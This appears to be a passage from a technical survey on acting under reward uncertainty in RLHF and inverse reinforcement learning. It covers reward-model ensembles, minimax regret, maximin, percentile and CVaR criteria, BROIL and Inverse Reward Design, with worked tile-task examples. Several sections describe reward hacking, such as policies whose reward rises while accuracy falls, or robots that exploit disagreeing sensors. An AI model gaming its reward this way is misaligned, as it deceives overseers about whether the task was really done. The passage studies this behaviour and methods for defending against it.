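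Combining the scores more cautiously doesn't help either. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

cautious reward = −t × ln E[ exp(−r/t) ]

Here r is the uncertain reward and t is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. A very large t gives the average reward, and a very small t gives the minimum. In between, the result is approximately the average minus the variance divided by 2t. But if every reward model scores a bad answer 2, the formula returns 2 for any t.

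Ensembles have helped in experiments but have not solved the problem. Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. About 37% of the test problems had a correct answer among the 32 candidates, but the full ensemble, choosing by average score, picked a correct one for only 10% of the problems. It did slightly better than single models on average, and no other way of combining the scores was clearly better than averaging them. The experiment covered one task and used a weak language model, which solved only 3% of the problems per attempt. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against several evaluators at first became more accurate on GSM8K. With further training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

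These failures are compatible with a theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) that ensembling mitigates reward hacking, because ensembling can reduce errors without removing them all.

### Making shared errors visible

One response is to make the reward models less alike. Pretraining them differently helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, and *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other approaches, including averaging the parameters of models trained under different conditions and combining specialised submodels. Such changes can make the models' errors less correlated, but models trained on the same preferences can still learn the same bias.

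One can also check the scores against evidence from outside the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when the judge was a language model that had not been trained on the preference data than when it was a reward model that had. Afrin and Shihab derive a bound on regret that uses two outside measures of quality whose errors must be unrelated. On GSM8K they could use the known correct answers as one measure, but with 80 problems the bound was too loose to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

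Other methods measure uncertainty differently. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes Yang and colleagues' 2024 Bayesian reward models as using uncertainty about the reward model to limit overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when either the model's uncertainty or the uncertainty in people's preferences is high. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses uncertainty estimates from ensembles or prompted language models in training. Where these methods rely on disagreement, they cannot detect an error shared by all the models or people being compared.

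*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead measures how much each answer differs from those the reward model can score reliably, and subtracts a multiple of this measure from the answer's score before choosing the best of n. This can flag a strange answer even if every reward model scores it highly. It can also penalise an answer that is unfamiliar because it is unusually good, as happened to the best policy in Breakout.

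The closest equivalent to Bayesian REX for language models is *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which infers a posterior over reward weights from preferences between outputs. It runs diagnostics on the posterior's uncertainty and tests whether the inferred reward is useful for training a policy. It uses a variational approximation to the posterior, so the approximation's tails need the same scrutiny as AVRIL's before anyone uses them for a safety bound.

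## If the reward is known only to lie in a range, which policy is safest?

A learner that can bound the regret of one policy can also search for the policy with the best bound. Researchers had already studied a similar search in Markov decision processes with imprecise rewards, where the designer knows only that the reward function belongs to an admissible set U. For example, a nurse might say that the robot loses between 1 and 20 points for bumping the bed rail, without saying which values are more likely.

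### What counts as safest?

The most common rule, maximin return, picks the policy that does best under the reward that is worst for it:

maximise over π: min over R in U of V(π, R)

Minimax regret instead picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise over π: max over R in U of regret(π, R)

Both rules need only the set U. The percentile criterion also needs a probability distribution over rewards, such as the reward posterior, and a level α. It picks the policy with the highest return g that holds with probability at least α:

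maximise g over π and g, subject to P( V(π, R) ≥ g ) ≥ α

In the simplified tile-crossing task, the penalty for a red tile is 1, 3 or 20, with posterior probabilities of 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03. The total penalty is then 4, 8 or 42 for the shortcut and always 6 for the detour.

| Quantity compared | Shortcut | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst return | −42 | −6 | Detour |
| Largest regret | 36 | 2 | Detour |
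| Return guaranteed with 95% probability | −8 | −6 | Detour |
| Return guaranteed with 85% probability | −4 | −6 | Shortcut |

Under minimax regret, the robot can do slightly better by choosing at random. If it takes the shortcut with probability p, its expected regret is 2(1 − p) when the penalty for a red tile is 1 and 36p when the penalty is 20. The two are equal at p = 1/19, where the maximum expected regret is about 1.89, compared with 2 if the robot never takes the shortcut. These figures are averages over the random choice. If the penalty is 20, the robot still loses 36 points on one attempt in 19, and the lower average doesn't help the patient on that attempt. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) excludes random choices by considering only deterministic policies.

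The argument for maximin is that it guarantees a lower bound on the return itself. The robot's total penalty never exceeds 6, whatever the penalty for a red tile. But maximin doesn't account for what the robot gives up for that guarantee. Suppose the penalty for a red tile is either 1 or 2.1. The shortcut's total penalty is then 4 or 6.2, and maximin still picks the detour, giving up a possible gain of 2 to avoid a possible loss of 0.2. Minimax regret picks the shortcut. One implausible reward is enough to make maximin pick the detour, because maximin treats it like any other reward in U.

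The problem grows when many rewards are uncertain at once. As Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, point out, treating the uncertainties as independent lets every parameter take its worst value simultaneously, as if everything in the hospital room were as fragile as it could possibly be. One remedy is to limit how many states can deviate from their expected values. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study such a budget, known as the "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice" model. Earlier work had shown that optimal randomised policies are efficient to compute in this model if only the rewards are uncertain. Wu and colleagues show that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even if a single final reward may deviate. (No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time that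 grows only polynomially with its size.)

Another remedy is to show the designer how much average return a cautious policy gives up. For uncertain rewards, Xu and Mannor compute every efficient tradeoff between performance under the expected model and performance in the worst case. In the tile task, always taking the shortcut raises the average return by 0.38 but lowers the worst return by 36.

A less obvious weakness of maximin is that its choice can depend on parts of the reward that demonstrations cannot reveal. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 40 points if the penalty for a red tile is 3 or 20, but nothing if the penalty is 1. Both routes reach the goal, so the demonstrator's choice between them cannot reveal this bonus. But the bonus changes the worst returns to −4 for the shortcut and −6 for the detour, so maximin now picks the shortcut. The percentile rule at 95% switches too,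 because it also compares returns across different rewards. Minimax regret does not switch, because a bonus that both routes receive leaves their regret unchanged.

### A game against an adversary

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, treat minimax regret as a game. They describe a policy by its occupancy frequencies f, where f(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. If r lists the reward for every state–action pair, the policy's return is r · f. A list f corresponds to a real policy if its entries are non-negative and, for every state s,

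Σ f(s, a) = start(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) f(s′, a′)

The left side counts visits to s, summed over actions. The right side adds the probability of starting there to the discounted arrivals from every state–action pair. The rewards also satisfy linear constraints, Cr ≤ d. Each row expresses a statement such as "the penalty for a red tile is at most 20" or "the penalty for a red tile is at least as large as for a white one". The constraints may come from an expert, from answers to questions, or from demonstrations if the learner assumes the demonstrations are optimal.

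The learner picks f. An adversary then picks an admissible reward r and a rival policy g to make the learner look as bad as possible:

min over f, max over g and r: r · g − r · f

The adversary's best choice of rival policy is the optimal policy for r, so the difference is the learner's regret. If the value of the game is δ, no policy can outperform the learner's by more than δ under any admissible reward.

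The regret game is much harder to solve than maximin. In maximin, the adversary minimises a linear function of the reward, and linear programming can solve the whole problem. In the regret game, the adversary maximises Vmax(R) minus a linear function. Since Vmax(R) is the maximum of many linear functions, regret is convex in the reward, and its maximum lies at a corner of the admissible set. If 50 rewards each have their own range, the set has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a quadrillion. *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009) proves that computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard.

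Regan and Boutilier avoid listing the corners by generating constraints only as they need them:

1. A linear program, the master problem, finds the best f against an adversary limited to a short list of rewards and rivals.
2. A subproblem removes the limit and finds the reward and rival that give f its largest regret.
3. If this regret is no larger than the master problem's value, f is optimal. Otherwise the new pair joins the list and the process repeats.

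Suppose the robot in the tile task starts with the shortcut. The subproblem finds that the shortcut's regret is largest, at 36, when a red tile costs 20 and the rival is the detour. Given only that pair, the master problem returns the detour, with a regret of 0. The subproblem then finds that the detour's regret is largest, at 2, when a red tile costs 1 and the rival is the shortcut. Given both pairs, the master problem returns a policy that takes the shortcut with probability 1/19. The adversary can't raise this policy's regret above 1.89, so the algorithm stops without using the middle cost of 3.

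At every round, the master problem's value is a lower bound on minimax regret, and the subproblem's value is an upper bound on the current policy's regret. A designer can therefore stop early and still have a valid bound. In Regan and Boutilier's tests on 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, the gap between the two values shrank very quickly in the first rounds.

The subproblem takes most of the time. Both the reward and the rival policy are unknown, and multiplying them gives a non-convex problem. Regan and Boutilier rewrite it as a mixed-integer program, which combines continuous variables with variables that must be 0 or 1. In outline, the adversary maximises

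Σ start(s) V(s) − r · f

subject to V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M × (1 − I(s, a))

where V and Q are the rival's state and action values. In each state, exactly one indicator I(s, a) equals 1, marking the rival's action. For the other actions, the large constant M makes the constraint irrelevant. The program needs an indicator for every state–action pair, so exact solutions are feasible only for small problems.

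Letting the indicators take fractional values makes the program much faster to solve. The relaxed program still finds an admissible reward, and the regret under that reward is a lower bound on the maximum. The relative error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%, but the reported regret can be too low, so it is not a valid safety guarantee. Solving the exact subproblem once for the final policy would provide one.

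### Can the robot settle regret one step at a time?

Dynamic programming, which works backwards through a task step by step, would be faster still. Regan and Boutilier doubted that it could work, because it would let the adversary choose rewards separately at each stage. But Rigter and colleagues give a recursion for regret and report that it finds an exact minimax-regret solution when the uncertainties at different state–action pairs are independent.

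A small example supports the doubt. A robot can take road B, which has a penalty between 0 and 11, or go without penalty to a junction and take road C or D, each of which has a penalty between 0 and 10. The three penalties are independent. Going to the junction and taking C is better than taking B, because its maximum regret is 10 rather than 11. However, the recursion computes the junction plan's worst case separately for each step and adds the results. For the first step, the adversary sets B's penalty to 0 and those of C and D to 10, for a regret of 10. For the second, it sets C's penalty to 10 and D's to 0, for another regret of 10. D's penalty cannot be both 10 and 0 under a single reward function, but the recursion still gives the junction plan a regret of 20 and picks B.

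The recursion overestimates regret here, so its results are conservative. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge this kind of overestimate when uncertainties depend on one another. They reduce it by letting the adversary change the parameters only every n steps, which takes more computation as n grows.

### Which questions are worth asking?

Regan and Boutilier mainly wanted to reduce the number of questions a person has to answer. Each question asks whether one reward is above the midpoint of its range, so either answer halves the range. They compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. "Halve largest gap" picks the reward with the widest range. "Current solution" multiplies each range by how often the minimax regret policy or the adversary's rival policy uses that state–action pair, and picks the largest product. If neither policy uses a pair, its reward does not affect the difference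 between them.

In the tile task, suppose the penalty for a red tile is between 1 and 20. The robot first asks whether it is more than 10.5. If so, the detour is optimal and the robot can stop asking, even though the penalty could still be anywhere from 10.5 to 20. If the true penalty is 3, the robot asks about 10.5, 5.75, 3.375 and 2.1875 before it knows that the penalty is above 2 and the detour is optimal. It could have learned this with one question by asking whether the penalty is more than 2, the value at which the two routes are equally good. "Current solution" chooses which reward to ask about, but the midpoint of the range isn't always the best value to ask about.

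In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, minimax regret with "current solution" questions found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It found a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50, but needed more questions to prove it. Most of the original uncertainty didn't matter to the choice of policy, since 67.8% of it, measured as the total width of the ranges, remained at the end. "Halve largest gap" questions reduced the total width to 15.6% of the original, but lowered regret more slowly.

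Regan and Boutilier also ran the process with maximin policies. Minimax regret with "current solution" questions soon achieved a higher worst-case return than maximin, even though maximin optimises that measure. This happened because the questions used with minimax regret removed more of the relevant uncertainty.

They then simulated a computer system that shares resources between two servers, with 90 states and 900 state–action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the pairs. With maximin, the questions covered just over 68%.

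The simulated users in these experiments always answered correctly, and the true rewards lay within the initial ranges. A real user's mistake would permanently remove the true reward from the admissible set, so the policy's true regret could exceed the reported maximum. With a Boltzmann posterior, the same mistake would only lower the true reward's probability. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

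### Listing the policies that could be optimal

The adversary's best rival is always optimal for some admissible reward. Such policies are called nondominated, and the tile task has two, the shortcut and the detour. A complete list of them removes the need for 0–1 variables in the subproblem. For each policy g on the list, a small linear program finds the reward that maximises r · g − r · f, and the largest of these maximum values is the maximum regret. Xu and Mannor instead use the list to write the whole problem as one large linear program.

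The πWitness algorithm, from *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010), builds the list starting with the optimal policy for any one admissible reward. It changes a listed policy's action in one state and uses a linear program to search for an admissible reward under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If it finds one, it adds the optimal policy for that reward. The list is complete when no such change to any listed policy yields such a reward.

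Once the list was available, computing minimax regret on very small problems took roughly a tenth as long as with the mixed-integer method. But the list can be very long. Its length depends mainly on how many numbers define the reward function, as these averages for problems with 64 states show.

| Numbers in the reward function | Nondominated policies | Time for πWitness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
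| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Brown and Niekum's gridworlds have eight feature weights and 81 states, so minimax regret might take about a day to set up there.

A partial list of policies can be enough to approximate minimax regret. Suppose that, under every admissible reward, the best policy on the list comes within ε of the optimum. Regan and Boutilier prove that the computed minimax regret is then at most ε too low, and that the chosen policy's true maximum regret is within 2ε of the minimum. If the learner may choose any policy, the 2ε bound can be reduced to ε, because the chosen policy's true maximum regret exceeds the computed value by at most ε and the computed value is never above the true minimum. In tests with 256 states and six reward parameters, 500 policies brought the error below 2%. Finding them took under two hours, after which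 each calculation of minimax regret took less than 0.4 seconds. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier add and prune policies while the user answers questions.

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, build the list faster by using the geometry of the admissible set. Each nondominated policy is optimal in one region of the set, and flat boundaries separate neighbouring regions. In the tile task, the regions are the red-tile costs below and above 2. The algorithm starts in one region, steps just across each boundary, solves for the optimal policy there, and continues until it finds no new regions. Unlike those in πWitness, its linear programs don't grow as the list gets longer, so its running time is proportional to the number of nondominated policies.

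That number can still be as large as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so the method is consistent with Xu and Mannor's hardness result. Oh and Kim therefore also tested an approximate version that follows random straight lines through the admissible set. They used problems with 64 states and four reward dimensions, which had about 10,700 nondominated policies on average. The approximate version came within 1% of the minimax regret in 32.5 seconds, using about 840 policies. πWitness took 243 seconds to come within 5%, but it needed only 72 policies because it searches first for those that improve the list most.

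*PAGAR* (2023) and *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) apply minimax regret to sets of rewards in inverse reinforcement learning. The resulting policy depends heavily on the set. If U is the feasible reward set of an optimal expert, the minimax-regret policy is to copy the expert. Minimax regret is more informative when the robot must work in a new environment or the demonstrations leave out some states.

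### Guaranteeing a return with a chosen probability

A designer with a posterior over rewards can use the percentile criterion to discount implausible ones. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) shows that some versions of optimizing this criterion can be solved efficiently, while others are highly intractable. In his slides on this joint work, *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty* (2007), Mannor explains that the problem is NP-hard in general, even when the transition probabilities are known.

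With 1,000 equally likely rewards and α = 0.95, for example, optimising the policy involves choosing which 50 rewards to ignore. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose them, and a policy that does well under one choice may do badly under another.

The problem becomes tractable if the rewards have a joint normal distribution with mean m and covariance matrix Σ. The percentile criterion then maximises the same kind of normal quantile that explained the Breakout errors:

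maximise over f: m · f − z √(fᵀ Σ f)

where z is the α quantile of the standard normal distribution. For α of at least 0.5, the problem is a second-order cone program, an extension of linear programming that allows limits on the length of a vector. Standard software solves such programs in polynomial time.

In Mannor's example, a machine wears out over 50 states. Repairing it in the last state costs 100 on average with a variance of 800, while repairing it one state earlier costs 130 with a variance of 20. Ignoring the small effect of discounting, the later repair is cheaper on average, but at 95% confidence its cost could be as high as 146.5, compared with 137.4 for the earlier one. The percentile rule switches to the earlier repair at a confidence level of about 90%.

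Rewards inferred from demonstrations may be far from normally distributed, as in the tile task. The penalty for a red tile has a mean of 1.81 and a standard deviation of 3.26. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would give the shortcut a 95% guaranteed return of −16.4, which is much too pessimistic, since the true figure is −8. At 99%, a level a cautious designer might choose, it would give −20.8, which is dangerously optimistic, since the true figure is −42.

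*Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) addresses this problem by protecting against every distribution in a set, such as all those with certain means and covariances. For some types of set, the problem remains a second-order cone program. If only the mean and covariance are known, Cantelli's inequality replaces z with √(α/(1 − α)), which is 9.95 at 99%, compared with 2.33 for z. The shortcut's guarantee is then −70.6, which is valid but loose.

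Contrary to Regan and Boutilier's objection, the percentile approach does offer a bound on performance, which holds with probability α, but only if the distribution over rewards is right. Minimax regret doesn't need a distribution, but it needs an admissible set that contains the true reward and excludes absurd ones, and such a set can be just as hard to specify.

### What minimax regret depends on

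Minimax regret also depends on the unit of reward. If we rescale the rewards in the tile task so that the two tile penalties sum to 1 under every hypothesis, the detour is still the better single route, but the best random policy takes the shortcut 7 times in 19 instead of 1 time in 19.

Adding an option can also change which policy minimax regret picks. Suppose a red tile costs either 1 or 3.25. The detour has a maximum regret of 2 and the shortcut 2.5, so minimax regret picks the detour. Then a third route opens, across 3 red tiles and no white ones. If red tiles cost 1, this route costs only 3, so the detour's maximum regret rises to 3 while the shortcut's stays at 2.5. Minimax regret now picks the shortcut, even though the robot never takes the new route. The switch is defensible, because the robot could have done better on the new route if red tiles cost 1. But a certificate based on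 minimax regret may need revising whenever the robot gains a new ability, even one it doesn't use. Adding a route would not change how maximin or the percentile criterion ranks the two original routes.

The worst-case rules can be combined with a posterior. If a set of rewards contains at least 95% of the posterior probability, any guarantee that holds for every reward in the set holds with at least 95% posterior probability. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) uses worst-case planning for the percentile criterion. Applying minimax regret to such a set gives a value-at-risk bound on regret without assuming that the rewards are normally distributed.

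In the tile task, the red-tile costs of 1 and 3 together hold 97% of the posterior. Over this set, the minimax regret policy chooses between the two routes with a fair coin, which limits expected regret to 1, compared with 2 for a single route. But if a red tile costs 20, the coin toss has an expected regret of 18, while the detour has none. The minimax calculation leaves out this case because it lies outside the 97%, whereas CVaR would include it.

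## How can a policy be trained to do well across the reward posterior?

The most direct way to improve a policy's value-at-risk bound is to search for changes to the policy that lower it. Brown and Niekum did this by hill climbing on a small grid of white and red cells, the task behind the tile-crossing example. They started with the best policy for the maximum-likelihood reward, under which red is only slightly worse than white. At each step they tried changing the policy's action in every state, one state at a time, and kept the change that lowered the 0.99 value-at-risk the most, until no single change lowered it. The final policy avoided the red cells.

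Hill climbing can stop too early. Suppose the robot takes the shortcut, and its actions on the detour's tiles all lead back to where it started. Changing its action in one state to send it towards the detour makes it walk back and forth without reaching the goal, so the search rejects that change, although changing several actions together would lower the bound. Brown and Niekum suggested more powerful search methods for larger problems, but value-at-risk can have many local optima whichever method is used.

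### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses a posterior to plan cautiously when the designer has written down a reward function. It treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. A designer writes a reward with particular training environments in mind, so the stated reward is informative only about choices that arise in those environments.

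Let μ(w̃) be the expected feature totals of a robot that optimises the stated weights w̃ in the training environment. If the intended weights are w, the model of the designer is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp( β w · μ(w̃) )

The model assumes that a designer is more likely to write rewards that produce good behaviour in training, and β measures how good the designer is at this. Inverting the model exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a limited set of alternatives or use a shortcut based on inverse reinforcement learning. In the shortcut, the robot solves the training environment with the stated reward, then acts as if it had received β demonstrations with the resulting feature totals.

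Their test environment, Lavaland, is a grid with a target, dirt paths and grass, with lava added only after training. Since no stated reward can lead the robot onto lava during training, the posterior for lava's weight is the same as the prior. A second test covers reward hacking. Two sensors always agree about the target in training, so the evidence constrains only the sum of their weights. In the new environment, some cells look like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that takes the stated reward literally goes to those cells, while the cautious robot goes to a target on which both sensors agree.

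*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a planner that produces cautious behaviour by maximising the worst-case reward, either for each state or for each whole trajectory, or by comparing rewards with those of some baseline features. Taking the worst case for each state is more pessimistic than taking it for the whole trajectory. If exactly one of two new terrains carries a 10-point penalty, a path across both loses 10 points under either hypothesis, but the state-by-state worst case counts a loss of 20.

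The baseline matters because adding the same features to every trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove, but can change which reward is worst. The goal bonus in the tile task exposed this weakness of maximin return.

In their experiments, this approach substantially outperformed taking the stated reward literally. But a worst-case planner avoids anything new, including a harmless patch of red flooring. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) limits this pessimism by training against the worst reward that is still correlated with the stated one. Its policies had better worst-case performance than earlier methods, but the guarantee depends on how strong a correlation the designer assumes.

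### Why average the tail?

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a compromise between average and worst-case performance. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ × E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[ψ(π, R)]

where ψ is a measure of performance, such as return, and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, BROIL finds the best policy for the posterior's mean reward. At λ = 0, it considers only the worst 1 − α share of the posterior.

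BROIL uses CVaR because optimising value-at-risk is NP-hard, and because value-at-risk doesn't reflect the size of the losses in the tail. A small example shows why value-at-risk is hard to optimise. Suppose policy A loses 100 points under 4% of the posterior, policy B loses 100 under a different 4%, and neither loses anything otherwise. At α = 0.95, both have a value-at-risk of 0. A policy that chooses between them with a fair coin has an expected loss of 50 under 8% of the posterior, so its value-at-risk is 50. A search that moves gradually from A to B therefore has to pass through policies with a higher value-at-risk than either. CVaR doesn't rise between them, because it is 50 for the coin toss and 80 for both A and B, whose worst 5% consists of 4% with a loss of 100 and 1% with none.

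For returns, CVaR is also never higher than the matching low quantile, so raising a policy's CVaR raises a lower bound on the return that the percentile criterion would guarantee.

Sampled posteriors consist of separate points, so "the average of everything at or below the quantile" can cover more than the worst 1 − α share. In the tile task, the shortcut's 5% quantile of return is −8, but 15% of the posterior gives −8 or less, with an average of −14.8. BROIL uses a definition that works for any distribution:

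CVaR[X] = max over σ: σ − E[ max(0, σ − X) ] / (1 − α)

For the shortcut, the best σ is −8. Only the return of −42 is below that. It is 34 points lower and has probability 0.03, so CVaR is −8 − (0.03 × 34) / 0.05 = −28.4.

### The linear program

This definition turns the whole problem into a linear program. As in the regret game, the policy is a list f of occupancy frequencies, and its return under the sampled reward Rᵢ is Rᵢ · f. Let pᵢ be the probability of that sample, usually 1/N, and let zᵢ be the amount by which performance ψᵢ falls short of σ. The program is

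maximise over f, σ and z: λ Σ pᵢψᵢ + (1 − λ) × ( σ − Σ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − α) )

subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

together with the usual constraints that make f the occupancy of a real policy. The program never makes zᵢ larger than necessary, because larger values lower the objective. (In their appendix, Brown and colleagues print a plus sign in front of the z term. With a plus sign, the objective could grow without limit.) The solution gives the probability of each action in a state as its share of that state's occupancy.

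Every quantity in the program is linear in f, so a standard solver finds the global optimum in polynomial time. Solving it for a 60-by-60 grid took about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to sample the rewards.

In the tile task, let p be the probability of taking the shortcut. At α = 0.95,

expected return = −6 + 0.38p

CVaR = −6 − 22.4p

The shortcut therefore has an expected return of −5.62 and a CVaR of −28.4, while the detour has −6 for both. BROIL picks the shortcut only if 0.38λ > 22.4(1 − λ), that is, when λ is above about 0.983. Randomizing between the two routes doesn't help here, because the objective is linear in p.

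So λ = 0.98, which seems nearly risk-neutral, still gives the cautious policy. The objective multiplies the posterior probability of a reward in the tail by λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α), not by 1 − λ, and that of any other reward by λ. At λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95, these multipliers are 10.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 21 to 1. Choosing λ by looking at the policies it produces is therefore safer than treating it as a percentage of caution.

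The program is this simple because BROIL accounts only for uncertainty about the reward. It averages over luck, such as whether the robot slips, before computing CVaR. If two lifting policies have the same average return under every reward, BROIL rates them equally, even if one occasionally drops a patient and makes up for it by being faster. Applying CVaR to luck is harder because the best action can depend on how well the attempt has gone so far. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that the best policy generally depends on the history. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) handles this by adding to the state a number that is updated during the attempt. Its method learns rewards from human feedback, but applies CVaR to the outcomes of individual trajectories rather than to the rewards that might be true.

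### Return, or improvement on the demonstrator?

The measure ψ can be the policy's return, V(π, R), or its advantage over the demonstrator, V(π, R) − V(πdemo, R). Brown and colleagues call the second version baseline regret. Both are linear in f, and the learner can use the demonstrator's feature counts to estimate the demonstrator's return.

The choice can reverse the result, depending on how the rewards are scaled. The table shows when BROIL, given a demonstrator who took the detour, picks the shortcut at α = 0.95.

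| What BROIL optimises | White tile always costs 1 | Tile costs sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Return | λ above 0.983 | Every λ |
| Advantage over the demonstrator | λ above 0.983 | λ above about 0.62 |

When the penalties for a white tile and a red tile sum to 1, the shortcut across two of each always has a total penalty of 2. The detour across six white tiles has a total penalty of 3 if the colours are equally bad, but only 0.29 if red is 20 times as bad. The detour is therefore the risky route when judged by return, and it does worst under the hypothesis in which red is least bad. Subtracting the demonstrator's return removes this effect because it compares the two routes under the same reward.

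Brown and colleagues found the same reversal in a grid with white and red cells, using one ambiguous demonstration and 2,000 sampled rewards. They scaled the weights so that their squares summed to 1, which also gives white cells a large penalty when red is only slightly worse. At λ = 0 and α = 0.95, the version that maximised return cut through a red cell. The version that optimised performance relative to the demonstrator avoided all red cells, and took shortcuts through them only as λ rose.

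"Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning" compared BROIL with two earlier methods. Maximum-entropy IRL, which ignores risk, produced an erratic policy that sometimes cut through red cells and sometimes moved away from the goal. LPAL, a maximin method by Syed, Bowling and Schapire, avoided red cells but copied the demonstrator's feature counts so closely that it didn't always finish quickly. The version of BROIL that measures performance relative to the demonstrator had a higher average and a higher CVaR than either. However, the comparison scored policies on the posterior, not on a true reward. BROIL's linear program finds the policy that maximises its objective on the posterior samples, so no other method can beat it on that objective there. The result therefore shows how far the earlier methods fall short on those samples, but not how well BROIL would do for a real demonstrator.

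A second experiment used a prior and no demonstrations. A factory machine ages through four states, and in each the operator can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheaper on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, especially for an old machine. With 2,000 sampled rewards and α = 0.99, the policy for λ = 1 never replaced parts. The policy for λ = 0 always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the middle two. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved CVaR with a small loss of average return.

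The same program can optimise regret itself, which neither version does, if we set ψᵢ = Rᵢ · f − Vmax(Rᵢ), where Vmax(Rᵢ) is a constant that a Bayesian IRL sampler has already computed. In the tile task with costs that sum to 1, the policy for λ = 0 then takes the shortcut 7 times in 19. The CVaR of its regret is 0.63, compared with 1 for the detour and 1.23 for the shortcut. The λ = 0 policy is also the minimax regret policy, because 3% of the posterior is enough to bring the worst reward into the tail.

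### Following the gradient

The linear program needs a list of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removed both requirements with a method called PG-BROIL. It represents the policy as a neural network and improves it by policy gradient, which makes actions that led to high returns more likely.

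Write vᵢ for the current policy's return under reward Rᵢ. For a fixed policy, the CVaR formula is made of straight segments that meet at the values vᵢ, so its best σ is one of them. At that σ, a small change in σ gives no improvement, so we can hold it fixed and differentiate the rest:

gradient = Σ pᵢ × ( λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) × [1 if vᵢ ≤ σ, otherwise 0] ) × ∇vᵢ

Each round of training has four steps:

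1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score the same trajectories under every sampled reward to estimate each vᵢ.
3. Try each vᵢ as σ and keep the best.
4. Update the policy with the weighted gradient.

The extra rewards require more calculation but no more experience in the environment. In effect, the policy trains on a weighted average of the sampled rewards, and the weights shift towards whichever rewards it currently does badly under.

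The formula gives full weight to the reward exactly at σ, which is too much when there are few rewards. In one test, Javed and colleagues used seven equally likely rewards and α = 0.95. The worst reward then makes up the whole tail, so CVaR is the return under that reward. But the formula multiplies the gradient of that return by (1/7)/0.05, or about 2.9, instead of 1. A setting of λ = 0.5 therefore behaves like λ = 0.26. The resulting policies still trade average return for CVaR, but not in the proportion set by λ.

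That test was a version of CartPole, where a cart balances a pole and earns an uncertain reward that depends on the cart's position on the track. The left side was better on average but could be worse than the middle. In a second test, a robot could cross a grey region, which gained it 5 points on average but carried a 5% chance of losing 500. In a third, a robot arm could pass through a region with an 80% chance of a 2-point bonus and a 10% chance of a 2-point penalty. As λ fell, average return fell and CVaR rose in the first two tests, and the arm entered the uncertain region less often in the third.

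### Learned rewards

Javed and colleagues then trained policies on posteriors that Bayesian REX inferred from a few ranked demonstrations. TrashBot has to collect rubbish without entering a grey border, and its posterior is inferred from three comparisons. The robot arm has to reach a target, and its posterior is inferred from five comparisons between recordings in which the arm never enters the uncertain region. The table gives averages per episode.

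| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Arm: steps in uncertain region | Arm: steps on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Best-fitting single reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX, mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

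GAIL trains a policy to be hard to tell apart from the demonstrator, and RAIL adds CVaR over individual trajectories. Bayesian REX is the most informative comparison because it uses the same kind of posterior but optimises only the mean reward.

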